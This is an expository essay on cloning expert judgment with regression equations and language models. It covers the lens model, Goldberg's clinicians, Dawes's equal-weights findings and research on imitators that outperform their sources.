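# What Cloning an Expert's Judgment Preserves and What It Loses

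## What does it mean to clone a person's judgment?

Cloning a person's judgment means building a model that, given the facts of a case, returns the verdict that person would have given. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s with short equations that imitate clinicians, loan officers and university admissions committees. Engineers now also do it with language models. The equations often imitate their experts closely, and *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) worked out when an equation will predict real outcomes better than the expert it imitates. It is much less clear whether the equation captures something of how the expert thinks or what the expert cares about, or only reproduces the expert's answers.

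### An admissions officer and three numbers

An admissions officer might score applicants to a graduate school out of 100 using three numbers: a score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standardised admissions test), an undergraduate grade point average (GPA), and a rating from 1 to 6 of how selective the applicant's college was. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used the same three in a study of graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The officer is the *judge*, the field's term for anyone whose judgments a researcher models, including physicians and weather forecasters. Each of the three numbers is a *cue*. The *criterion* is what she is trying to predict, which here is how well the student will turn out.

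At Oregon the criterion could be measured because the faculty later rated the students on a five-point scale, but often no such measure exists. Dawes's example is "professional self-actualization", which a department might well care about. It has no good definition, and nobody could assess it until at least twenty years after the students had finished their doctorates. A large part of the appeal of modeling the judge is that it requires no data on the criterion.

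The officer's *policy* is whatever rule takes her from the cues to a score. She may not be able to say what it is, but regression can recover an approximation from her past scores. In the standard form that Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, gives for such models, hers would be:

score = a + b₁ × GRE + b₂ × GPA + b₃ × selectivity

Least squares finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between her scores and the equation's scores across all the applicants. This is ordinary regression, except that the equation predicts the officer's opinion of each applicant instead of the applicant's later record. Armstrong suggests at least 20 cases if the researcher invents them and more than 100 if they are real, because the cues in real files tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

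Suppose (the figures are invented) that the regression returns this:

score = −60 + 0.1 × GRE + 15 × GPA + 2 × selectivity

Dawes asks how anyone is supposed to compare an applicant who has a GRE of 750 and a GPA of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. This officer rates them almost equally. If both come from colleges with a selectivity of 3, the equation gives them 70.5 and 69.5. She may never have asked herself how many GRE points make up for a tenth of a grade point, but her scores imply that fifteen do.

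The multipliers are her *revealed weights*, but they can't be compared directly because the cues are on different scales. The multiplier for GPA is 15, which is 150 times the one for the GRE, but one grade point spans the entire range of serious applicants, while one GRE point is a tiny difference. Researchers therefore usually put the cues on a common scale by measuring them in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread). If the standard deviation in her pile of files is 60 for the GRE and 0.25 for GPA, an increase of one standard deviation raises her score by 6 points for the GRE and 3.75 for GPA, so by this measure she gives more weight to the test.

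The equation will predict some of her scores incorrectly. Part of the error comes from her own inconsistency, since people often give different answers to identical cases. Another part may arise because her policy includes something no weighted sum can express, such as a cue whose meaning depends on another cue.

Estimating a judge's weights in this way is called *policy capturing*. It aims to describe the judge, and a researcher might use the result to show the officer what she has been rewarding. *Judgmental bootstrapping* replaces the officer with the equation, so that next year's applicants get their scores from the formula. (Dawes coined the term from the image of forecasters lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics.) Armstrong treats policy capturing and judgmental bootstrapping as synonyms, and the computation is the same. But policy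 capturing fails if the model misdescribes the judge, while bootstrapping fails if the decisions get worse, and a model can fail in one way without failing in the other.

Both differ from a regression of the students' actual results on the cues, which Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called an actuarial model. That model requires a record of outcomes, and it isn't a clone of anyone because it doesn't use the officer's judgments.

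### The lens model

The usual picture of how the judge, the cues and the criterion fit together comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who developed it to study visual perception. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the lens analogy to his colleague Fritz Heider. A person can't see tomorrow's weather, so she looks at it through cues she can observe today, such as temperature and rainfall, as if through a lens.

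In the diagram, the cues are in a column down the middle, with the criterion on the left and the judgment on the right. Lines connect each cue to both sides. The line on the left shows how strongly the cue is related to the criterion in the world, and the line on the right shows how strongly it is related to the person's judgment. The two halves are symmetrical because Brunswik held that understanding a judgment requires studying the environment as well as the person. An arc over the top connects the judgment to the criterion. The strength of that connection, normally measured as a correlation, is called the judge's *achievement*.

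Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, extended the model from perception to professional judgment. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes that step as the precursor to much of the work on policy capturing. In his 1955 study, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount it, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could measure each clinician's accuracy and compare the cues the clinician relied on with the cues that correlated with IQ. The median achievement, meaning the correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test scores, was 0.47.

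The review *Determinants of linear judgment* credits three papers from 1964 with giving the lens model an important impetus. Two came from Hammond's circle and one was by Ledyard Tucker. They produced the lens model equation, which splits a judge's achievement into separate components. Tucker's paper began as a referee's report on someone else's manuscript, according to the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2004), an association of researchers in this tradition.

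Pure policy capturing uses only the right half of the lens, so it can show that the admissions officer relies on the GRE but not whether she should.

### From corn judges to language models

The idea of fitting an equation to an expert predates the lens model. Dawes credits it to Henry Wallace, later Vice President under Roosevelt, whose 1923 agricultural article proposed using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind." Wallace used data that a researcher named Hughes had published in 1917. Experts had rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and their ratings agreed substantially. Armstrong reports that a model of a typical expert correlated closely with the experts' ratings but only slightly with the yield, and that it showed the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

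Four decades later the United States Air Force had a use for the method in assigning recruits to jobs. Joe Ward, who worked at its personnel laboratory at Lackland, tells the story in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*. He and his colleagues had recognised that mathematics could already solve the assignment problem if someone supplied a table of what each recruit would be worth to the Air Force in each job. Everyone told them that nobody knew those values. Ward's team replied that in that case the Air Force could dismiss its job counsellors and assign people at random. Since the counsellors were presumably doing something useful, the team decided to fit regression models to their judgments and fill in the table with the models' predictions, so that the counsellors' past decisions stood in for what the Air Force wanted.

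AI developers can clone a person's judgment in several ways, and regression is still the simplest. They can also fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a huge quantity of text and training it further on the officer's old files, each paired with her decision, until it assigns her decisions a high probability.

A *reward model* is a network that reads something, such as a chatbot's answer, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers often train one on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, A and B. If r is the model's score for an answer, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high when the person chose A and low when the person chose B. Developers can then train a second system to produce outputs that the reward model scores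 highly. The ratings usually come from many people, though one trusted person's ratings would be enough. Like the counsellors' equation at Lackland, the reward model supplies a payoff that nobody could write down.

Prompting is the loosest kind of cloning, because it involves no fitting. The developer writes the officer's weights into an instruction (test scores first, then grades, then the college) and a language model applies them to each file. This too has a forerunner at Lackland, a method Ward describes called policy specifying. The judge builds the formula directly, looks at the scores it produces, and adjusts it until they seem right. Both methods depend on the judge knowing her own policy, or at least recognising it when she sees it.

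Language models also relax a condition that the early researchers thought essential. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, required every cue to be a number or a category, and the judge to see only those cues. He knew that clinicians also use interviews and impressions, but he thought the contribution of such material was "experimentally impossible to assess" in an uncontrolled setting. A fine-tuned model can read the reference letters and the personal essay along with the grades, so it has access to much more of what the officer saw. But the researcher no longer has a short list of cues, each with a weight.

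### Outputs, process and values

A clone of the admissions officer might preserve her outputs, giving the scores she would give. It might preserve her process, the steps she takes to get from a file to a score. Or it might preserve her values, the goals she pursues in choosing whom to admit and would still have if she learned that one of her cues was misleading.

A clone's outputs are the easiest part to check. We can have the clone score files that were held back when it was built, then correlate its scores with the expert's. Even the earliest clones could do very well on this test. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. For one judge, the best weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.948 with the ratings, while the reliability of the judge's two rounds was only 0.876, so the equation matched the ratings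 more closely than the two rounds matched each other. For the other judge, the correlation was 0.829, and a weighted sum could not account for 17.7 percent of the variation in the ratings even after Hoffman allowed for the judge's unreliability.

Hoffman argued that the equation doesn't show that the first judge was adding up weighted cues, and wouldn't show it even if it predicted every rating exactly. Suppose that the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two cues. Then the positive square root of X² + 2XY + Y² predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is just (X + Y)² multiplied out. The first formula describes someone who adds two numbers, while the second describes someone who squares, multiplies, adds and takes a root. Since both formulas fit the ratings, we can't tell from the ratings which method the judge uses, or whether the judge uses either.

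Hoffman took the term *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystal structures differ, so a chemist who determines only their composition can't tell them apart. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman called the regression equation a paramorphic representation of the judge because it was correct at its own level of description but did not describe the structure underneath. Dawes later took the word to mean that judges do not compute a weighted average. Hoffman claimed only that nobody knows how accurately the equation represents the judge's process, so some judges may compute one.

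He accepted this, writing that a model need not resemble anything inside the organism so long as it predicts. That is reasonable for predicting more ratings of the same sort, but it can fail for other kinds of cases, as his own example shows. The two formulas agree only while X + Y is zero or more, as it always is with ordinary test marks. If X is −2 and Y is −1, the sum is −3 but the square root is 3. No amount of the original data could distinguish the two models, yet one now rates the case as bad and the other as good, and which to trust depends on the process behind the judgment.

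Values are even harder to infer, as the corn judges show. Their equation gave heavy weight to the length of the ear. They may have wanted a big harvest and wrongly believed that long ears would produce one. But corn judging was also a competition in appearance. Wentz, in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that length was of no value for picking seed, and concluded that the points on the judges' score card were "entirely for show purposes." So a judge who rewarded length may have simply admired a handsome ear and made no mistake. The same weight fits both explanations. If the judges learned what Wentz found, one who cared about yield should stop rewarding length, while one who cared only about looks would continue. A clone of either judge would also continue unless someone changed it.

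## Why can a clone be more accurate than the person it copies?

Everything in the admissions officer's equation comes from her own scores, so it contains no information about graduate school that she lacks. It may still predict her applicants' outcomes more accurately than she does, because her scoring is inconsistent. Goldberg writes that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness affects his judgment. The officer might give one applicant 66 and another with identical numbers 75, and on average such differences can only make her less accurate. A regression on hundreds of files averages these differences out, and the resulting equation gives both applicants the same score.

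But the equation also drops anything the officer gets right that a weighted sum can't express. Cloning her improves accuracy only if her inconsistency hurt her accuracy more than those insights helped it. With a record of outcomes, a researcher can measure both effects.

### The lens model equation

The officer's achievement, r_a, is the correlation between her scores and the outcomes. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) To break r_a into parts, we first rescale the scores and the outcomes so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then the average, across applicants, of score times outcome.

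Next, split each score into the value her equation predicts and a residual, which is whatever the equation missed. Do the same to the outcomes, using a separate equation that predicts the outcomes themselves from the same three cues. Multiplying score by outcome now gives four products. The two that pair a prediction with a residual average out to zero, because least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. That leaves prediction times prediction and residual times residual, which are the two terms of the lens model equation in the form Tucker gave it in 1964:

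r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

*Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is low if test scores, grades and selectivity have little to do with how students turn out, and no linear formula using those cues can exceed it. *Consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the officer's scores and her own equation's predictions. *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, so it is high if her weights order the applicants much as the best weights would. (R_e and R_s are also the standard deviations of the two sets of predictions on this scale, and the square roots are the standard deviations of the residuals, which is why they appear as multipliers.)

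*Residual agreement*, C, is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Suppose the officer gives an applicant five points more than her equation does. If she was just in a good mood, the applicant is no more likely than anyone else to do better than the cues predict, and C will be near zero over many such cases. If she noticed that this combination of grades and college is better than it looks, C will be positive.

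The name "consistency" is a little misleading. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, use 1 − R_s² to estimate occasion noise, the term Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use in their book *Noise* for variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next. But an officer who perfectly followed a rule too complicated for any weighted sum to reproduce would also have an R_s below 1, so R_s alone can't distinguish inconsistent judgment from a complicated rule.

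The clone's scores are the predictions of the officer's equation, with no residual. Setting R_s to 1 reduces the lens model equation to G·R_e, which is the clone's correlation with the outcomes. Subtracting the officer's achievement gives the clone's advantage:

advantage = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The quantity before the minus sign is the accuracy gained by removing her inconsistency, and the quantity after it is the accuracy lost when the linear model misses something valid in her judgments. Goldberg noted that if a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes perfectly, the second quantity is zero, and the clone of any judge with some accuracy will outperform the judge. He added that as R_s approaches 1, the clone and the judge become indistinguishable.

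### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

To find out which quantity is larger in practice, Goldberg reanalysed data from Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started the argument over clinical and statistical prediction. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics and rate each patient from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scale scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The criterion for accuracy was the patient's diagnosis, psychotic or neurotic. Meehl picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores distinguished psychotic from neurotic patients. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a very poor substitute for a clinician.

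Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings and also to a composite judge, whose rating of each patient was the average of all 29. His results for the full set of patients were:

| | Typical clinician | Composite of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Residual agreement (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Judge's correlation with diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.35 |
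| Clone's correlation with diagnosis | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical clinician, the clone's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.313. The clinician's own accuracy is 0.286, the sum of 0.313 × 0.77 (0.241) and 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 (0.045). Goldberg's figure of 0.28 is slightly lower because he averaged the accuracies of 29 people, and the equation doesn't hold exactly for averages. Removing the clinician's inconsistency raised accuracy by 0.072. Losing the valid residual, which reflects some insight that the linear model missed, lowered it by 0.045, more than half of that gain. The clone's net advantage is therefore about 0.027.

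The advantage was small but widespread. Of the 29 models, 25 (86 percent) were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The largest gain was 0.07, and the largest loss was 0.01.

A regression fits the cases used to build it better than it fits new ones, so Goldberg also built the models on some of the patients and tested them on the others. When he built them on half the patients, the models were still more accurate than the clinicians they copied in 86 percent of comparisons. This fell to 79 percent with a seventh of the patients (123) and 72 percent with a tenth. At the clinic where the clinicians had been most accurate, he fitted 11 weights to only 33 cases. The models were still more accurate in 62 percent of comparisons, though the average gain had shrunk to 0.01.

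The clinicians did better than their models in one group of 181 patients, with an average correlation of 0.20 against 0.13. In the equation for that group, matching was only 0.24 and residual agreement was 0.19, so nearly half of the clinicians' accuracy came from the part of their judgment that the regression left out.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than cloning individual clinicians. The composite had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, and modelling the composite lowered its accuracy slightly, to 0.33. Random errors tend to cancel when 29 people's ratings are averaged, so there was little noise left for a regression to remove. The residual was also more often right, as the rise in C from 0.08 to 0.13 suggests. The drawback of averaging is that every clinician has to read every file, whereas a clinician's ratings are needed only once to fit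 an equation.

The choice of clinician mattered more than either method. The most accurate clinician's judgments had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses and the least accurate's had 0.14, a gap far larger than any gain from cloning. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best judge without a record of outcomes, which people who resort to bootstrapping don't have. High consistency, as measured by R_s, didn't help identify the best judge because R_s was unrelated to accuracy.

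Goldberg also describes an earlier experiment in which Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson (1961) trained people to judge objects by a rule the experimenters had invented, so the correct answers were known. The objects came in 180 combinations of size, shape and colour, and the effect of each cue depended on the others. By the end of training, one person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct values, while a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89. The model ignored the interactions between cues, but it was still more accurate because its consistency improved accuracy more than ignoring the interactions reduced it.

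### How often the clone does better

In a 2007 draft of *Determinants of linear judgment*, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled lens model statistics from 78 papers, which covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean achievement was 0.55, and their clones' was 0.64. These averages come from the draft, and the published version (2008) uses a somewhat different collection of 249 environments from 86 papers.

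The advantage of 0.09 is three times what Goldberg found, but 208 of the 259 tasks behind it were laboratory tasks. Experimenters often built these so that a weighted sum captured everything there was to know, which left a judge no chance to show any other kind of valid insight. The clone's average advantage was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field. The clones' figures were also calculated with the formula G·R_e, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only new cases can really test a clone.

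Expertise made a larger difference. The clone's advantage averaged 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. Residual agreement was 0.03 among novices and 0.17 among experts, so cloning an expert discarded much more of it. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experience lets people use relationships that a linear model can't represent. The advantage was also smaller when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves than when an experimenter gave them the numbers.

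In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn during the task, arguing that professionals rarely get such feedback. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, the models' average advantage in accuracy over the judges was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The 95 percent confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the pooled evidence doesn't establish that a clone is more accurate than the expert it copies.

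Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the model was more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their results for each task, rounded to two decimal places, show the model ahead in 35, the judges ahead in 11 and 6 ties. The judges' clearest wins came in a 1963 study by L. C. Grebstein, in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their Rorschach tests and were more accurate than their models by 0.14 to 0.19. But the ten clinicians in Hammond's 1955 paper, whose estimates came from a study by F. J. Todd, were less accurate than their models by 0.05 at the same kind of task, so the type of task doesn't determine whether the judge or the model is more accurate. Six polygraph examiners judging whether suspects had told the truth also outperformed their models, by 0.06.

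Sixteen insurance managers who predicted which salesmen would succeed outperformed their clones by 0.08. This is surprising because the managers were inconsistent. Doherty and colleagues report that their R_s ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on files held back from the fitting, so the clones had plenty of noise to remove. But each file had more than 60 cues and the researchers had only 200 files for fitting, so the regression may have replaced the managers' errors with its own.

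Kaufmann and Wittmann also ran a second analysis with statistics from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann's *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), which corrected for measurement error and similar problems. The models' advantage rose to 0.23 and, unlike in the first analysis, was larger for experts than for novices. That figure estimates what perfectly reliable measurements would show, so an admissions office shouldn't expect that much improvement.

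### Errors that survive cloning

This procedure doesn't change G. If a corn judge mistakes long ears for a sign of a big harvest, the clone will make the same mistake every time. Fitting a model to several judges cancels the mistakes they don't share, but Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser (1965) that such a model will still weight a cue badly if the judges have "common misconceptions" about it.

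Removing noise can even reduce accuracy. If a judge's weights are so wrong that G is −0.2, with R_e at 0.5, R_s at 0.8 and C at zero, the judge's correlation with the outcomes is −0.08 and the clone's is −0.10. The clone does worse because it applies the bad weights consistently, whereas the judge's inconsistency reduced their effect.

Some errors don't show up in the lens model equation because, as Doherty and colleagues point out, differences in average level don't affect correlations. An officer who scores every applicant ten points too high will have the same achievement as one who doesn't, and her clone will make the same error. If the university admits everyone above a fixed score, it will admit too many people whether it uses her scores or the clone's.

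Doherty and colleagues also object to treating every difference between judges as an error. *Noise* uses the term "stable pattern noise" for a person's consistent departures from what colleagues would say. Doherty and colleagues reply that a judge's policy reflects her goals and values as well as her training, so two people may differ because they honestly disagree. The composite of 29 clinicians was more accurate than the typical clinician, but it was no longer a copy of anyone. That may not matter for a diagnosis. But if the admissions officer is cloned to preserve her particular view of what makes a good student, averaging her judgments with her colleagues' would defeat that purpose.

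### Language models that outperform their sources

Unlike a regression, a language model doesn't remove noise automatically. For each file, least squares estimates the officer's average score. A language model trained on her decisions learns probabilities instead. If she admits 70 percent of applicants with a certain record, a well-trained model will assign "admit" a probability of 0.7. If it then picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, it will reject 30 percent of these applicants, as she does, copying her inconsistency along with her policy.

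Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned, and close to 0 it nearly always gives the most probable answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an imitator can surpass all the people it imitates only if the temperature is lowered, at least when those people all answer the same kinds of question equally often. At a temperature of 1, the imitator's expected performance is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best person's. At a low temperature, it gives the most popular answer, which amounts to a majority vote. *Transcendence* also proves that a low-temperature copy of a single expert will outperform the expert if the expert's only mistakes are random and spread evenly over the possible answers.

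Researchers tested whether a model can outplay the people it learned from, using a database of about a billion chess games played online in 2023. They trained three models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the move it rates most likely, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came in a small number of positions, presumably ones where weak players are likely to blunder, but in different ways.

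The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. If many players at that level make the same mistakes, a majority vote will repeat them. Cronbach and Gleser make this point about common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole effect as the removal of errors and say it gives no evidence of solutions beyond those of a human expert.

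*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how much voting can improve accuracy when errors are independent. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each held a mixture of true and false beliefs about it, and trained a small language model on the experts' writings. When there were 100 experts and each was right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert. The model did well at a temperature of 0 because about 20 experts agreed on the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scattered their votes over many false ones. If 30 of the 100 had shared one false belief, that would have been the most popular answer, and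 the model would have given it every time.

Abreu and colleagues argue that an imitator can surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because then the most common answer to a legal question comes from lawyers. They accept that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. In their simulations, models trained on enough such specialists were almost always right, even when each specialist knew only 1 percent of the facts. Questions were harder when no single specialist knew all the facts needed and the model had to combine knowledge from two. Simple guessing strategies could get 20 percent of these questions right. The model got 34 percent right when it had to answer directly and over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step.

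*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways an imitator could beat people. Three of them correspond to these effects: averaging out noise, drawing on specialists, and interpolating between what different people know. A computer may also have better prior assumptions, so a model trained on astronomers' records might detect a cycle in the data that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham knew of no clear example of this in a language model. The remaining way is through tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but can't put into words.

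Drawing on specialists and interpolating between people both require more than one person, so neither can help a clone of the admissions officer. In Cunningham's mathematical model, if one person records everything she has observed and the computer starts from her assumptions, it will answer every question exactly as she would. If her answers are noisy and the computer has enough of them, it will do better than she does. If she records only part of what she has observed, it will generally do worse than she does on questions outside that part.

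Tacit knowledge can also come from one person. People can often recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced, and a model trained to predict their ratings can search for text that scores highly. Cunningham cites a system that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's evaluations of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, although Cunningham notes that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. A clone trained on the officer's ratings of admissions essays could guide the same kind of search, and might find an essay that she would rate above any she could write.

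## How precisely do a person's judgments fix the weights?

In 1972, Dawes retracted his explanation for a clone's accuracy, writing, "I was wrong." In 1971 he had given the usual explanation, which is that the equation keeps the judge's policy and drops the noise. He had since built equations whose weights did not come from any judge.

### Random weights and equal weights

For each of several prediction tasks, Dawes put the cues on a common scale and reversed some of them so that a higher value always pointed towards the outcome. A research assistant's program then built 10,000 equations for each task, drawing a random weight for each cue and removing any minus sign. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight.

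The tasks included Goldberg's psychiatric patients, the Oregon graduate students and Yntema and Torgerson's ellipses. In the other two, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students in psychology at Illinois from ten measures, such as aptitude scores, college grades and ratings by peers. The correlations with the true outcomes, as Dawes gave them in 1979, were:

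| Task | Judges | Clones | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

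In 1972 Dawes wrote that random weights did better than the clones in all his examples. His table shows them ahead in three of the five and behind in the other two, and in 1979 he claimed only that they did about as well. Equal weights beat the clones every time. In three rows they even beat a regression on the outcomes themselves, because there were too few cases to estimate that regression's weights reliably. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting such a regression over equal weights. (The figure of 0.19 for the Oregon committee is shaky, since only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings.)

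Equal weights must predict better than random weights do on average. If each cue correlates positively with the outcome, the sum's correlation with the outcome is the total of those correlations divided by the sum's standard deviation. Suppose four cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.5 with one another. The total is 1.2 and the standard deviation is √10, or 3.16, so the sum correlates 0.38 with the outcome. The sum would do no better than a single cue only if the four cues were identical, which would raise the standard deviation to 4. The same reasoning applies to the random equations, because averaging them gives the equation with equal weights.

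The judge is still useful despite these results, because somebody had to choose the cues and know whether each one predicted a better or worse outcome. Dawes thinks this is where expertise lies. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the coded features did predict it. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, objects that choosing the relevant cues is already a form of weighting, because it gives everything else a weight of zero. That is a fair objection to the claim that weights don't matter, but it doesn't support the claim that a clone is accurate because it has recovered how much the judge cares about grades relative to test scores.

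### Reversed priorities, similar scores

Suppose the admissions officer also rates each applicant's reference letters, and we measure all four cues in standard deviations from the average. She gives test scores, grades, selectivity and letters weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A colleague reverses the order, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Assume that every pair of cues correlates 0.5, since applicants who are strong on one cue tend to be strong on the others.

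To find the covariance of their scores, we multiply each of her weights by each of her colleague's, multiply each product by the correlation between the two cues, and add up the results. The four products that pair a cue with itself are 4, 6, 6 and 4, which add up to 20. All sixteen products add up to 10 × 10, or 100, so the twelve that pair different cues add up to 80. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.5 gives 40, so the covariance is 20 + 40, or 60. By the same method, the variance of each officer's scores is 30 + 35, or 65. The correlation between their scores is 60/65, or 0.92.

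If the cues were uncorrelated, only the products pairing a cue with itwould count, and the correlation would be 20/30, or 0.67. The two officers disagree sharply only about applicants who are strong on some cues and weak on others. For example, an applicant 1.5 standard deviations above average on test scores, 0.5 above on grades, 0.5 below on selectivity and 1.5 below on letters gets +5 from one officer and −5 from the other. Such applicants are rare when the cues are positively correlated.

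A high correlation with someone's judgments is therefore weak evidence about their priorities. If the officer's consistency is 0.8, a clone with her true weights will correlate 0.80 with her scores, and a clone with her colleague's weights will still correlate 0.74. Goldberg found 0.77 for his typical clinician, so a researcher who saw only the 0.74 would have little reason to suspect that the clone's weights were in reverse order. A high matching score (G) is also weak evidence that an officer's priorities are right. If the best weights for predicting the outcome were 4, 3, 2 and 1, an officer who used 1, 2, 3 and 4 would still have a G of 0.92.

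Accuracy is highest at the best weights but falls off very slowly around them, a pattern Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called a *flat maximum*. It occurs because the error added by a wrong weight depends on the square of the mistake. In Dawes's example, a single cue correlates 0.71 with the outcome, which leaves an average squared error of 0.50. Using a weight of 0.41 or 1.01 instead of 0.71 adds the square of 0.3, or 0.09, and raises the error only to 0.59. With several uncorrelated cues, the added errors are summed. Dawes concluded that linear models are of great practical use for making decisions, but are "lousy models of human judgment" because almost any data will fit them.

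The maximum is not always flat. If each pair of the four cues in the example correlated −0.2, the two officers' scores would correlate only 0.25. Shanteau cites work by Gary McClelland showing that equal weights do clearly worse when cues are negatively correlated, and adds that this is the case in many real choices. The psychiatric patients may be an example. Psychotic patients tend to score higher on the schizophrenia and paranoia scales and lower on the depression scale, so Dawes had to reverse some scales. If a reversed scale normally rises with one that was not reversed, the two would then have been negatively correlated, which might explain why equal weights reached only 0.34 there, against 0.46 for the regression.

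Negative correlations also appear once someone has thrown out the options that are worse in every way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but he notes that only eight bullets remained after excluding those that another bullet beat on both effectiveness and harm. Among those eight, gaining on one meant giving up some of the other, so the choice of weights decided which bullet won. Equal weights weren't neutral either, because the two risk ratings were almost perfectly correlated and harm was in effect counted twice.

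### High correlations from the wrong formula

So far the officer has really been adding up weighted cues, and only the weights have been in doubt. But a weighted sum can also fit well when the judge combines the cues in some other way. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented a clinician who rates, without noise, how neurotic patients are from two test scores, A (1 to 8) and B (1 to 3). When A is 1, raising B from 1 to 3 raises the rating from 15 to 25. When A is 6, B makes no difference. When A is 8, the same rise in B lowers the rating from 36 to 32.

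The best weighted sum correlates 0.93 with these ratings, but the correlation doesn't show that the sum gets the direction of B's effect wrong for every patient with a high A. It makes this error because it adds 1.5 points for every point of B, whatever the value of A.

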